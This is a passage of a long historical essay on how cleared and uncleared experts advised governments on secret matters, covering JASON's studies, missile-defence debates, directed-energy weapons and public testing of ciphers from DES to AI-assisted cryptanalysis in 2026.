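Officials who ask JASON for a review often suspect the answer already. One sponsor gave Finkbeiner the hypothetical example of an agency director whose technology does not work. His own advisory board recommends further research, but he thinks it is being polite, so he goes to JASON. In a real case, JASON told the Pentagon that an electrically powered gun for army tanks would require too many miracles, and the programme ended. POGO's *JASON and the Bureaucrats* describes a State Department official who paid $20,000 for a review of a proposed "hafnium bomb", a supposed hand grenade with the power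 of a small nuclear weapon. The scientists found fatal flaws, and Congress soon stopped the work.

These stories probably overstate JASON's influence. JASON does not formally track what happens to its studies, most of its reports go into classified programmes, and people tend to retell the cases in which the sponsor listened. The officials in those cases already wanted a candid answer when they asked. Still, an official who only suspects that a project is hopeless may not be able to stop it until a respected outsider with access to the details agrees.

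### Bombing North Vietnam

By the summer of 1966, American aircraft had been bombing North Vietnam for over a year, partly to stop it supplying the war in the south. JASON studied whether the bombing was working. According to the Pentagon Papers, officials from the Pentagon, the CIA, the State Department and the White House briefed the scientists, who concluded at the end of August that the campaign had had no measurable direct effect on North Vietnam's ability to support the fighting at its current level. One reason, according to Palladium, was that nearly 100,000 people worked full time on repairs and four or five times as many worked part time, so they fixed the damage as fast as the Americans inflicted it.

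Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, had become interested in building a physical barrier against the supply routes instead. The scientists thought that would fail too, and one of them, Richard Garwin, listed more than 30 ways to defeat it. They proposed an electronic barrier. Aircraft would scatter small noisemakers on the trails and microphones in the trees, and circling planes would relay any sounds to a computer centre, where operators would call in air strikes. The system would cost up to $1 billion.

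McNamara flew to Cape Cod to discuss the plan, then approved it although military opinion ranged from sceptical to hostile. The scientists thought it needed more study, and they were right. The sensors proved unreliable, and the Air Force disliked taking targets from a computer operator. The equipment did better in early 1968 at Khe Sanh, a besieged Marine base. One officer later testified that American casualties there would have been twice as high without it.

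The barrier is strong evidence of influence, because McNamara overrode the armed services to build what JASON had proposed. The scientists had less influence on the bombing. McNamara, who had asked them the question, accepted their findings and copied lines from one of their reports into a memo to President Johnson. But the final decision was Johnson's, and he continued the bombing until November 1968, a year after McNamara resigned.

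JASON was also free to choose its own subjects. Some members decided to study the use of nuclear weapons in Vietnam after hearing a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff suggest that it might be good to "throw in a nuke once in a while". In their 1967 report, they argued against the idea on technical grounds alone, calculating, for instance, that keeping a strip of land too radioactive to cross would take thousands of bombs a year. According to POGO, the defence researcher Seymour Deitchman said in 2003 that, as far as he knew, talk of using nuclear weapons in the war stopped after the report. This is one man's memory, and it is unclear whether anyone had come close to using them. But JASON might never have written the report if it could study only assigned subjects.

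When antiwar activists publicised JASON's part in the war, many members quit.

### The 1995 study of nuclear testing

The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992, and by 1995 the Clinton administration had to decide how strict a permanent international ban should be. Some officials wanted to allow very small explosions. The Department of Energy, which runs the weapons laboratories, asked JASON whether such tests would add much to confidence in the weapons the country planned to keep.

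*Nuclear Testing* (Drell, Cornwall and colleagues, 1995) examined the experimental and theoretical evidence for each type of weapon. Its 14 authors included academics and veterans of the weapons laboratories, so the panel could question the laboratories' claims with help from people who had designed the weapons. It concluded that the United States could maintain a safe and reliable stockpile without tests. The Heritage Foundation's *Will America Remain a Nuclear Power?*, which opposed a ban, pointed out that the panel had qualified this conclusion by saying that tests below a kiloton could add to long-term confidence and that an unforeseen problem might force the country to leave the treaty.

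The summary is dated 3 August. On 11 August President Clinton announced, in the White House's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1995), that he would seek a ban on nuclear explosions of any size. Finkbeiner credits the study with allowing Clinton's administration to sign the treaty the following year. The order of events supports that, although officials had debated the issue for months and are unlikely to have settled it in eight days. Clinton cited assurances from the energy secretary and the directors of the weapons laboratories. The directors had something to gain, since the administration was promising their laboratories a large research programme in place of tests. JASON had no laboratory to fund, so its agreement was more useful to a president who expected opposition.

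Critics discounted the panel's conclusions even though its members had clearances. In a Senate debate recorded by govinfo, one senator said he looked forward to a separate report from the laboratories by "real nuclear weapons experts". The Heritage Foundation noted that the panel's chair, the physicist Sidney Drell, had earlier defended the opposite conclusion, and called his reasons unclear. Drell had held clearances for decades, so first-time access to secret data cannot explain his change of mind.

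The panel did not control publication either. Its summary was unclassified, but the Department of Energy "owned" it and had not formally cleared it for release, according to an account published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). On 4 August a senator read an extract aloud to support $50 million for very small tests, which the account's author considered a use of the extract out of context. The department then gave the full text to another senator, and the summary became public the same day. Without the leak, Clinton might well have announced his decision before any outside scientist could read the argument for it.

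The treaty still needed the Senate's approval, and in 1999 the Senate voted it down.

### Two breaks with sponsors

JASON's independence makes it useful but has twice nearly led to its closure. In 2002 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which supplied almost half of JASON's budget, told it to admit three new members. JASON replied that they did not meet its standards. DARPA then ended its funding and cancelled the contract through which other agencies paid for JASON's studies. After a series of calls among defence officials, the Pentagon office directly above DARPA took over the contract.

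That office caused the second break. The contract was a general agreement under which any agency could order a study. According to an official in *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel* (Aftergood, 2019), the office was due to award a new five-year contract in March 2019. Three days before the old one expired, the office cancelled the competition. It offered to pay for a single study, under terms that would have excluded the other agencies. The Pentagon said that this made economic sense. JASON cost about $7 million a year, and POGO calculated that the Pentagon spent that much every six minutes.

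Four weeks later, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, stepped in. It had three JASON studies under way. Congress then ordered the Pentagon to resume its support, and when the Pentagon requested no money for it, legislators added $3 million, as FAS reported in 2020.

JASON survived both times because it had more than one customer. Its members could also refuse an order because they had university salaries. RAND's analysts in the 1950s had neither advantage to the same degree. But JASON still needed a contract from some agency to get clearances, secure rooms and computers, and in both years its survival depended on officials and legislators who happened to value it.

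JASON is still operating. MITRE, the non-profit company that manages the group, has an order worth up to $7.0 million that runs to the end of February 2027, according to HigherGov (2026), a commercial database of federal contracts. The overall contract was due to expire in August 2026. In May the Pentagon began looking for an organisation to manage the group after that. It planned to consider only university-affiliated and federally funded research centres, citing the need for unbiased research (HigherGov, *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete*). JASON had about 70 members, according to the notice.

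### Plutonium pits and the right to publish

Conventional explosives compress a nuclear weapon's plutonium core, called the pit, to start the chain reaction. FAS's *Jason Releases Summary of Long-awaited Plutonium Aging Report* explains that designers worried that decades of radioactive decay might damage pits. If pits wore out quickly, the United States would need an expensive factory to make new ones.

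People without clearances helped bring about the first JASON study of the problem. Nuclear Watch New Mexico, a campaign group, could not check the laboratories' data, so, by its own account, it asked Senator Jeff Bingaman for a law requiring an independent review by a contractor with the necessary clearances. Bingaman got the requirement through Congress as an amendment to the defence bill for 2004, and JASON received the work.

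In a 2006 report, JASON reviewed the laboratories' assessment of how long the pits in nuclear weapons would last, which drew on old test records, experiments and computer simulations. JASON judged the method valid, concluded that the pits in most types of weapon would last at least 100 years, and accepted the laboratories' proposed remedies for the others. An American Physical Society newsletter reported the next spring that the findings had cast doubt on the need for the Reliable Replacement Warhead, a new weapon that the Bush administration wanted. Congress refused to fund the warhead for 2008.

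Finkbeiner writes that a JASON study helped to doom the new weapon. The study was not the only cause, since legislators also objected that the administration had not explained what the weapon was for. NNSA, the weapons agency, countered that plutonium was only one of several things that could fail with age, along with the explosives and other components. JASON's study of plutonium pits did not settle whether those other parts would fail.

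JASON examined pits again in 2019, but wrote a short letter instead of a full study. It said that the government had not given enough priority to research on ageing, and urged it to restore pit production "as expeditiously as possible" (JASON, 2019). The weapons agency has used the letter to justify its plan to make 80 pits a year. But according to *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are 'Aging Slowly'* (Liang, 2026), the plan dates from 2018, so JASON's advice cannot have caused it.

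Congress then commissioned a third study, which JASON finished in March 2026. Its summary was unclassified but restricted to the weapons agency and its contractors. The agency, which had kept JASON going in 2019 after the Pentagon dropped it, blacked out everything when the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group critical of the production plan, requested the summary under the Freedom of Information Act. The group's *NNSA Fully Redacts Vital Documents on Nuclear Weapon Cores* (2026) asked in July whether the agency was suppressing findings that did not suit its programme.

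The agency released the summary on 7 August. JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026) found that the plutonium "appears to be aging slowly" and that the changes so far do not cast doubt on present performance. It gives no new figure for how long pits will last. It still recommends establishing production, as an option that "may be needed" if problems appear later.

Both sides can use these findings. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Unredacted Congressional Study Undermines NNSA Rationale for Nuclear Core Production* (2026) treats them as proof that there is no hurry. Spaulding and Asplund (2026), in *The U.S. government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits*, observe more cautiously that the recommendation to build lacks the urgency of the 2019 letter. A supporter could reply that the factory takes many years to build, so if the government waited for clear signs of decay, it would start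 too late. The full report might show how much time there is, but the weapons agency has not released it, and JASON's members are not allowed to publish it themselves.

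## Missile defence: arguments that did not depend on secret data

Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin also held clearances and could not publish secrets, but in March 1968 they made a detailed public case against missile defence in *Scientific American*, relying mostly on physics that readers could look up. Bethe had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos during the Second World War and had just won a Nobel Prize. Garwin, a physicist at IBM, was one of the JASON members who had proposed the electronic barrier in Vietnam.

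Their article, "Anti-Ballistic-Missile Systems", was mainly about Sentinel, a missile defence system meant to protect the whole country from a small Chinese attack, which Robert McNamara had announced in September 1967. Radars would detect incoming warheads, and interceptors carrying nuclear explosives would destroy them. Spartan, a long-range interceptor, would work above the atmosphere and cover a large region, while the short-range Sprint would catch warheads in the last seconds of their fall.

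### The argument and its premises

Above the atmosphere there is no air to slow light objects, so a metal-coated balloon travels alongside a heavy warhead and can look the same on radar. Clouds of thin wire, known as chaff, can hide a warhead from radar. The defender can shoot at everything and run out of interceptors, or wait until the atmosphere slows the balloons and chaff. By then only the Sprint interceptor can reach the warhead, and it protects too small an area to defend a whole country.

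A nuclear explosion at high altitude strips electrons from the air, and the free electrons absorb and bend radar waves. This "blackout" can hide later warheads for minutes. An attacker could explode its first warhead to cause a blackout, and the defender's own interceptors could also cause one. The Defense Science Board (1966), a Pentagon advisory panel, put blackout first in its list of technical problems.

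Finally, Bethe and Garwin argued that the attacker could respond cheaply. It would see the defence being built over several years, and balloons and extra warheads cost less than radars and interceptors. China did not yet have long-range missiles, and many people assumed its first ones would be too crude to carry decoys. Bethe answered in Time's *The ABM* that Chinese deployment "will probably be determined by our ABM system".

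The behaviour of balloons in a vacuum and of radio waves among free electrons was textbook physics. Estimates of how long a blackout would last at a particular radar's frequency depended partly on secret test data. The claims about costs and Chinese engineering were judgements. Two defenders of missile defence, Amoretta Hoeber and David McGarvey, later complained that the article assumed sophisticated Chinese technology.

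The conclusion did not need every premise to hold. If decoys, blackout and extra warheads each had an even chance of defeating Sentinel, and those chances were independent, Sentinel would have a one-in-eight chance of surviving all three. So a secret radar that could pick out decoys would have weakened the argument without refuting it.

The authors' clearances gave readers some assurance that no such radar existed. In a letter printed in *Reactions to the Guidelines for the Practice of Operations Research* (1972), Garwin wrote that he had been in official contact with the Defense Department about strategic forces for more than a decade. Readers still had to trust that the two men were honest and had been given access to the relevant compartments.

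Other experts with access had reached a similar view, at least of a larger system. In January 1967 President Johnson met every past and current presidential science adviser and Pentagon research director. According to Doty (1972), in *Can Investigations Improve Scientific Advice?*, they all said that a nationwide defence against Soviet missiles would not work and should not be deployed. A minority favoured a thin defence against China, the kind of system that McNamara announced eight months later as Sentinel. He never published his reasoning.

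### The Senate debate

Congress approved the first funding for Sentinel with little debate. According to Doty, the public took notice only when the Army began acquiring land for missile sites near Boston, Chicago and other cities. By then, scientists who had tried and failed to stop the system from inside the government had left office, and they joined local campaigns against it.

On 14 March 1969 President Nixon replaced Sentinel with Safeguard, which used essentially the same equipment to protect Minuteman, the American long-range missiles in underground silos, from a Soviet attack. Decoys now mattered less, because a Sprint interceptor defending a small missile field could wait until the atmosphere had separated them from the warheads. Critics focused more on the radars, and Garwin pointed out that an attacker who destroyed two of them would leave every Minuteman undefended.

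A Senate subcommittee held six days of hearings that month, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Strategic and foreign policy implications of ABM systems* (1969). National Educational Television's *ABM Hearings* (1969) broadcast testimony from Jerome Wiesner, a former presidential science adviser who opposed the system, and the physicist Edward Teller. The Armed Services Committee then approved Safeguard by 10 votes to 7. Canada's ambassador reported that the dissenters planned a minority report, and that most commentators could not remember an earlier one against a major defence system (University of Toronto, *Washington, DC to External- Senate Vote on ABM Deployment*, 1969).

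Garwin's access also let him check what officials said about their advisers. John Foster, the Pentagon's research director, told senators that he had discussed Safeguard with the President's Science Advisory Committee before the decision. Garwin, a member of the committee, wrote that Foster had brought Safeguard to them on 17 March, three days after Nixon announced the decision.

Senators could draw on more than public arguments. In July 1969, Senator Stuart Symington moved to close the doors and clear the galleries (Congressional Record, 1969). The secret session did not produce agreement, and on 6 August senators split 50–50 on an amendment to stop Safeguard (Voteview, *91st Congress > Senate > Vote 54*, 1969). A tie defeats an amendment, and the vice president also voted against it.

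| Date | Proposal | For | Against | Roll call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1968 | No ABM construction money for a year | 34 | 52 | Voteview, vote 469 |
| August 1969 | No money for Safeguard, even for research | 11 | 89 | Voteview, vote 53 |
| August 1969 | No money for Safeguard, but research on other systems may continue | 50 | 50 | Voteview, vote 54 |
| August 1969 | No deployment, but research may continue | 49 | 51 | Voteview, vote 55 |
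| August 1970 | No money for additional Safeguard sites | 47 | 52 | Voteview, vote 483 |

The scientists' arguments probably moved some votes between 1968 and 1969. The August 1969 votes fit those arguments, since many senators who would not end research were willing to stop deployment. In the Congressional Record, Senator Edmund Muskie accepted that scientists might yet develop an effective ABM but opposed deploying one prematurely. Other things had changed too. The new president was a Republican, so Democrats could oppose the system without embarrassing their own leader, and voters near the proposed sites were angry.

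### Calculations with official numbers

The critics had a weaker case when they disputed whether Minuteman needed protection, because the answer depended on how many large SS-9 missiles the Soviet Union would have by 1975, how accurate they would be, and how many warheads each would carry. Wiesner admitted to Time that people on his side lacked vital data and picked reasonable-looking numbers "to make whatever point serves our purpose".

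Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist who had made his name at RAND by warning that American bombers were vulnerable, calculated that about 5% of the Minuteman force would survive an attack by about 500 SS-9s. George Rathjens, a former Pentagon scientist then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), calculated 25%. Doty was not surprised by the gap, because the assumptions were uncertain, and remarked that the calculation required only high-school mathematics.

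Wohlstetter thought it a matter of professional conduct and complained to the Operations Research Society of America, whose members use mathematics to analyse how systems perform. In September 1971 the society published a committee's findings, although five of its 12 council members objected. The committee faulted Rathjens for errors and for biased assumptions about how well the silos would withstand attack. It also found that Wiesner had wrongly accused Foster of altering an estimate from 500 SS-9s to 600, when the two figures were for different years. Hoeber and McGarvey, who supported the committee, added that the critics had counted the cost of all 12 Safeguard sites as the cost of defending Minuteman.

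Rathjens, Wiesner and the physicist Steven Weinberg replied in a 26-page statement. According to The Harvard Crimson's *ABM Critics Defend Senate Presentation* (1971), they said many of their calculations used information from the administration, much of it "incorrect or incomplete", and that the Defense Department's first estimates had agreed with Rathjens about the silos. They also objected that one of the report's authors had once worked for Rathjens and quit.

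The critics' complaint about the data is fair, but it also shows why their argument was risky. An outside expert who borrows an official figure can be wrong as soon as officials revise it. The critics also made some of the errors themselves, such as Wiesner's confusion over the years.

The committee barely examined whether Safeguard would work. Doty, who sympathized with the critics, considered that the main question. Suppose, for example, that the United States needs 300 of its 1,000 Minuteman missiles to survive, that each arriving warhead has a 90% chance of destroying one missile, and that Safeguard can stop 80 warheads. Enough missiles would survive an attack by up to 777 warheads without Safeguard, or up to 857 with it. Safeguard therefore makes the difference only if the Soviet Union attacks with 778 to 857 warheads, and the Soviet Union could cancel that effect by building 27 more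 SS-9 missiles with three warheads each.

On these invented figures, Safeguard saves at most 72 missiles, whatever the secret estimate of the Soviet force. Secret data could change the conclusion if it showed that the defence would stop many times more warheads than assumed. Hoeber and McGarvey objected instead that the United States could also expand its defence as the threat grew. In that case the relative cost of interceptors and warheads is decisive, as Bethe and Garwin had argued in 1968.

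### What the scientists changed

Safeguard went ahead in 1969, and the government had spent about $4 billion on it by the spring of 1972. But Doty credits the critics with a major role in ending plans to defend the whole country. Senator John Stennis, who managed the defence bill, led the effort to cut them from the programme in 1970. By Garwin's account, the Pentagon also came to accept the critics' view that a smaller system designed for missile silos would protect Minuteman better.

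The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited each country to two sites, and the Senate approved it by 88 votes to 2. This suggests that the case against nationwide defence had won wide acceptance, and Doty believed that years of private talks had helped to change Soviet opinion. But Nixon's officials had defended Safeguard as a bargaining chip. After the vote, the deputy defense secretary called the system a "catalyst" for the arms agreements, according to the U.S. Army's *Senate ratifies ABM Treaty*. If that is right, deploying a system that might not work helped to secure limits on such systems. The scientists' technical argument could not settle whether that was worth the money.

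Private advice from experts with full access had not prevented Sentinel. The public campaign came within one Senate vote of stopping its successor, although homeowners who did not want missiles nearby also helped.

### Lasers and particle beams

In March 1983 President Reagan asked scientists to develop a defence that would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". Bethe and Garwin, writing with colleagues, again argued that such a defence was unlikely ever to protect the whole nation ("Space-based Ballistic Missile Defense", *Scientific American*, 1984). Other physicists disagreed, and the American Physical Society set up a panel to study directed-energy weapons, meaning lasers and particle beams that could destroy missiles in flight.

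According to Physics Today's *APS releases report on directed-energy weapons*, the panel saw classified information and got extensive help from government laboratories and contractors. Its members included people from the Air Force and the nuclear weapons laboratories. The American Physical Society paid for the study with its own funds and $200,000 from each of two foundations, and took no federal money.

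In return, the government reviewed the text before publication. The panel submitted a draft it believed was unclassified on 25 September 1986. In December the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization (SDIO), which ran Reagan's programme, said roughly half of it was classified. Panel members went through it with officials paragraph by paragraph, often replacing the disputed material with their own calculations or references to published work. Lawyers and classification officials from several departments then read all 800 pages. In March 1987 the panel rejected a censored version because the cuts damaged the report's integrity, and negotiations restored some of the material. The report came out on 23 April.

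The American Physical Society's *Science and Technology of Directed Energy Weapons* estimated that every candidate weapon needed at least a hundredfold improvement in power and beam quality before anyone could seriously consider it for missile defence. Excimer lasers, which produce short pulses of ultraviolet light, had reached about 10 kilojoules per pulse. A ground-based weapon would need at least 100 megajoules, 10,000 times as much. The panel concluded that it would take a decade or more of intensive research just to make an informed decision about whether such weapons could work.

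A physicist without a clearance could have calculated how powerful a laser would have to be. Working out how far existing lasers fell short also required knowing how powerful the best ones were, and some of that information was secret. The panel had access to it, which settled the point. George Pake, who chaired the review committee, wrote in a letter to the society, quoted in Physics Today, that no existing secret information would invalidate the report's basic conclusions. He added that the security review had removed only a minuscule part of the report, and that the one significant loss was a detailed discussion of some ways an attacker could defeat the weapons.

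Supporters of the programme still disputed the findings, but on technical grounds. Gregory Canavan of Los Alamos published a 70-page critique, and the panel's chairmen answered him on ten issues in *Debate on APS Directed Energy Weapons Study* (Canavan, Bloembergen and Patel, 1987). The panel's access was less useful when the programme's plans changed. During the study, SDIO shifted its short-term plans to weapons that destroy missiles by hitting them, which the panel had no mandate to examine.

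### Would any plausible secret reverse the conclusion?

Pake's assurance suggests a test outside experts can apply to their own advice. They list the facts they lack, give each the plausible value least favourable to their conclusion, and check whether the conclusion still holds. If secret excimer lasers had been 100 times as powerful as the published ones, they would still have fallen short by a factor of 100. RAND's belief in the missile gap would have failed the test, because a low count of Soviet missiles was plausible and would have reversed it. The critics' estimates of Minuteman's survival would also have failed, though their argument that an attacker could overwhelm Safeguard would have passed.

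An expert whose advice depends on a secret fact can still make the advice conditional on that fact and ask for that specific fact. If the advice does not depend on secret information, but an insider tells an official that such information refutes it, the official can ask which premise is wrong.

"Plausible" has to exclude remote possibilities, or no advice would pass. The operations research committee set a nearly impossible standard for opponents of the ABM. It said they must show the system to be undesirable in "all reasonable sets of future conditions", while supporters needed only one set in which it was desirable. Garwin compared this to buying car insurance without asking what it costs or how likely an accident is.

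Experts without access may also misjudge what is plausible, because they would not have heard of a secret breakthrough. A few trusted colleagues with clearances can help by confirming that no such breakthrough exists, as Pake's committee did. They need to check again as the technology advances, because their confirmation covers only what was known when they looked.

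## Cryptographers: secret claims tested in public

Cryptographers outside government have often managed without colleagues who hold security clearances, because they could test official claims themselves. Since the 1970s, governments and companies have published most of the ciphers that civilians use. Only the key, a number that differs from user to user, has to stay secret. Anyone who doubts that a published cipher is secure can try to break it, and can prove success by decrypting a message that someone else encrypted.

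A failed attack proves less than a successful one. If hundreds of skilled people attack a cipher for 20 years without breaking it, it is probably strong, but an intelligence agency may have a method that none of them thought of. Outside cryptographers also did not know why an agency preferred one design to another.

### The Data Encryption Standard

In the mid-1970s the US National Bureau of Standards, now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), chose a cipher from IBM to protect the government's unclassified data. The NSA advised on the design. The cipher took effect as the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977, and banks soon used it too.

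Critics thought the cipher's 56-bit key was too short. They also distrusted a set of tables central to the cipher, because IBM and the NSA would not explain how they had chosen the numbers in them. Some critics suspected that the NSA had planted a weakness in the tables.

Examining the first worry took only arithmetic. A 56-bit key has 2^56 possible values, or about 72 quadrillion. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University proposed a machine with a million chips, each testing a million keys a second, that could try every key in about 20 hours. In *Exhaustive Cryptanalysis of the NBS Data Encryption Standard* (1977), they estimated that it would cost about $20 million, which an intelligence agency could easily afford, and expected the cost to fall quickly. Officials disagreed. Participants in a workshop that the bureau held in 1976 estimated a higher cost and doubted that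 anyone could build such a machine before 1990.

In 1993 Michael Wiener, a Canadian cryptographer, published a detailed design for a cheaper machine. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built one in 1998.

| Machine | Status | Cost | Average time to find a key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffie and Hellman, 1977 | Proposal | $20 million | 10 hours |
| Wiener, 1993 | Detailed design | $1 million | 3.5 hours |
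| Electronic Frontier Foundation, 1998 | Built | Under $250,000 | About 4.5 days |

The foundation's machine won a public contest by finding a key in 56 hours, a somewhat lucky result because it had tried only about a quarter of the possible keys. Earlier that year Robert Litt, a senior Justice Department official, was still stressing how hard it was to find a key, citing a volunteer effort that had taken 14,000 computers four months.

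The 1998 machine showed that DES keys were too short, but not that the machine Diffie and Hellman proposed could have been built for $20 million in 1977. It was about 11 times slower than their design, despite two decades of progress in chips. The comparison is rough because a small group built the 1998 machine on a tight budget, but the officials may well have had the better estimate of what was possible in 1977. The critics were still right that the keys were too short, because the government was choosing a cipher for decades of use.

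An internal NSA history, declassified much later, records that the agency had tried to persuade IBM to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48, and that the two compromised on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of possible keys to search, so a 56-bit key was 256 times easier to find by search than a 64-bit one. The critics had not needed this document to make their case, because it rested on the key's length, which was public and which no secret information could change.

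Outside critics were wrong to suspect the tables in the Data Encryption Standard (DES). In 1990 the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a powerful new way of analysing ciphers and found that DES resisted it surprisingly well, while versions with different tables were often much weaker. Don Coppersmith, who had worked on the cipher at IBM, explained in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its Strength Against Attacks* (1994) that its designers had known of the method by 1974 and had chosen the tables to withstand it. After discussions with the NSA, they kept this secret because the method would also work against many other ciphers.

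People with access had tried to reassure the critics. In 1978, after a staff investigation, the Senate Intelligence Committee reported in an unclassified summary that the NSA had not tampered with the design. It also confirmed that the agency had convinced IBM that a shorter key was adequate. But it could not explain what the tables were for, so sceptics had to take the committee's word that there had been no tampering.

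The critics were right about the question they could settle by calculation, but their suspicion about the one that depended on secret information was wrong. The suspicion was still reasonable, because the NSA had an interest in reading other people's messages, and they were right to ask the government to publish the design principles whether or not it was correct.

NIST followed a version of that advice when it replaced DES. In 1997, a year before the foundation finished its machine, NIST invited cryptographers worldwide to submit ciphers and attack one another's entries in public. It accepted 15 candidates and in 2000 chose one designed by two Belgians. The NSA later approved the result, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), for top secret information. This is strong evidence of influence, since outsiders had gone from criticising a government cipher to designing one.

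### Clipper: five experts with access and one without

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a chip called Clipper for encrypting telephone calls. The government would keep a copy of each chip's key, split between two agencies, so that police with legal authority could listen. The chip's cipher, Skipjack, was classified, so outside cryptographers could not test it.

To meet this objection, the government gave five outside experts classified access to examine Skipjack. One of them, Walter Tuchman, had led the DES team at IBM. They had only weeks, so they relied heavily on the NSA's own evaluation and added some tests of their own. In their interim report in July, they found no significant risk that anyone would discover a shortcut for breaking the cipher. Skipjack's key was 80 bits long, 24 bits longer than DES's. If the cost of computing halved every 18 months, it would take 24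 halvings, or 36 years, for a full search of Skipjack's keys to become as cheap as a search of DES keys was in 1993.

The experts also reported that Skipjack's strength did not depend on keeping the algorithm secret. Many cryptographers remained unconvinced because they had to trust five people the government had picked, who could not show their evidence.

Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, had no access to the secret design, but the NSA lent him a prototype device that used the same system, and he studied how it behaved. *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994) showed that a user could keep the strong encryption while preventing the police from reading the messages. The NSA did not dispute the finding, but replied that people who wanted to escape surveillance had simpler ways to do it. The plan's opponents had been making the same point, and it was probably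 true.

The government declassified Skipjack in 1998. Cryptographers soon found an attack on a version with one of its 32 rounds of scrambling removed, which left a thin safety margin, but nobody has published a practical attack on the full cipher. So the five experts seem to have been right about the cipher. Their interim report did not cover the rest of the system, where Blaze found the fault, so an official would have been wrong to read it as approval of Clipper as a whole.

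Blaze's paper embarrassed the programme, but its effect is hard to judge. Industry and civil liberties groups had opposed Clipper from the start, few people bought the devices, and foreign customers had little reason to want a phone that American police could tap.

### Thirteen cleared members out of 16

During the Clipper dispute, officials often told critics that they would think differently if they had seen the classified facts. Congress asked the National Research Council, which organises expert studies for the government, to review all of cryptography policy. Its 16-member committee included both Hellman and Ann Caracristi, a former deputy director of the NSA. Thirteen members had clearances and could receive secret briefings.

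The committee's report, *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), concluded that the public could have a reasonable debate about encryption policy without classified information. The cleared members found that the secret material mattered to particular operations but was not essential to understanding why the policy took the form it did or how it should develop. The committee recommended that no law should bar Americans from making, selling or using any kind of encryption, and that the government should gradually relax its export controls.

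This answered the officials' argument in a way that Diffie and Hellman could not have in 1977. A cryptographer without a clearance can argue that no plausible secret would reverse a conclusion, but people who have seen the secrets can say so with more authority. The membership also helped, because it would have been difficult to dismiss a former NSA deputy director as naive about intelligence, or Hellman as a friend of the agency.

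The finding applied to the general direction of policy, so secrets could still matter to some questions about cryptography, and the committee itself recommended relaxing export controls rather than ending them. The committee's influence is uncertain. The administration loosened the controls later in 1996 and removed most of them in 2000, roughly in the direction the committee had advised, but software companies had lobbied hard for the same thing, and foreign competitors were already selling strong encryption.

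### A public warning that few acted on

Encryption needs random numbers, because an eavesdropper who can predict them may be able to work out the key. In 2006 NIST published a standard with four approved ways to generate them. One, called Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA and used constants whose origin nobody had explained.

At a cryptography conference in August 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed that whoever chose the constants could have given themselves a back door. They said they were not accusing anyone of doing so. In November, Schneier publicised the problem in Wired and advised people not to use the generator under any circumstances.

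NIST left Dual_EC_DRBG in the standard for another six years. The security company RSA had made it the default in a widely used software package, but many cryptographers did not press the matter because the generator was slow and they assumed nobody would choose it. In September 2013 newspapers reported, from documents leaked by the NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that the agency had worked to weaken encryption standards. Within days NIST advised against using the generator. In December Reuters reported that RSA had made it the default under a $10 million contract with the NSA. RSA denied that it had knowingly put a back door in its products.

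The 2007 warning covered everything that outsiders could establish from the published standard. They could not find out whether anyone had kept the means to use the back door, or that the NSA had paid to spread the generator. Insiders at NIST did not know everything either. Records released later showed that one of its scientists had asked in 2004 where the constants came from. A colleague on the drafting group replied that the NSA had rejected generating them openly and that he was not allowed to discuss it in public.

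NIST could still have acted on the warning alone. It would have lost very little by removing one slow generator out of four, and the possible harm from keeping it was large, so even a modest chance of a back door justified removing it. In this case, better access might have persuaded officials to do what they already had sufficient grounds to do.

In 2014 NIST asked a panel of outside experts to review how it developed standards. The members included Ronald Rivest, co-inventor of the widely used RSA algorithm, and the Belgian cryptographer Bart Preneel. NIST gave them access to its records and staff, though the NSA's side of the affair stayed secret. The panel recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers so that it could assess the NSA's advice and reject it if necessary. NIST withdrew its support for the generator that year.

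### 7,775 locked phones

Public testing works for ciphers, but much of the argument over encryption concerns facts that only the police have. In January 2018, FBI director Christopher Wray said that in the previous fiscal year encryption had kept his agents out of 7,775 devices they had legal authority to search. He called this an urgent public safety issue. The bureau wanted technology companies to guarantee access for the police.

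In May the Washington Post reported that the true figure was probably between 1,000 and 2,000, with one internal estimate at 1,200. The correction came from the FBI, which explained that it had drawn on three databases and counted some phones more than once. Outside cryptographers could not have discovered this error because they could not inspect the databases.

*Keys Under Doormats* (2015), by fifteen computer scientists including Diffie, Rivest, Blaze and Schneier, made the cryptographers' main argument, that any system of guaranteed police access would create weaknesses for criminals and foreign spies to exploit. That argument did not depend on whether there were 7,775 locked phones or 1,200. But legislators also had to judge how much the police would gain from access, and the only number available for that was several times too high.

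### The discoveries of 2026

Anthropic still followed the custom of publishing in July 2026, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two results its researchers had obtained with an AI model. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other improved on earlier attacks against a simplified version of AES. Neither affected any system in use.

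The cryptographer Matthew Green explained in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that the HAWK attack was easier to check than the AES result. The HAWK attack ran in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so Anthropic could hand over the code and let anyone confirm that it worked. The AES result was a subtler speed-up. A computer-checked proof can help verify such claims, but human experts still have to check that it proves the right statement.

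Green was hopeful about such work. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), he said there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at finding flaws, because the world was then moving to new post-quantum algorithms. Any algorithms that survived this scrutiny would deserve more confidence.

Public testing worked again with Anthropic's 30 November theoretical attack on the post-quantum standards, which outsiders could judge within days. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, wrote in *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) that the attack had little immediate relevance to anyone without a quantum computer "noticeably larger than the size of the universe".

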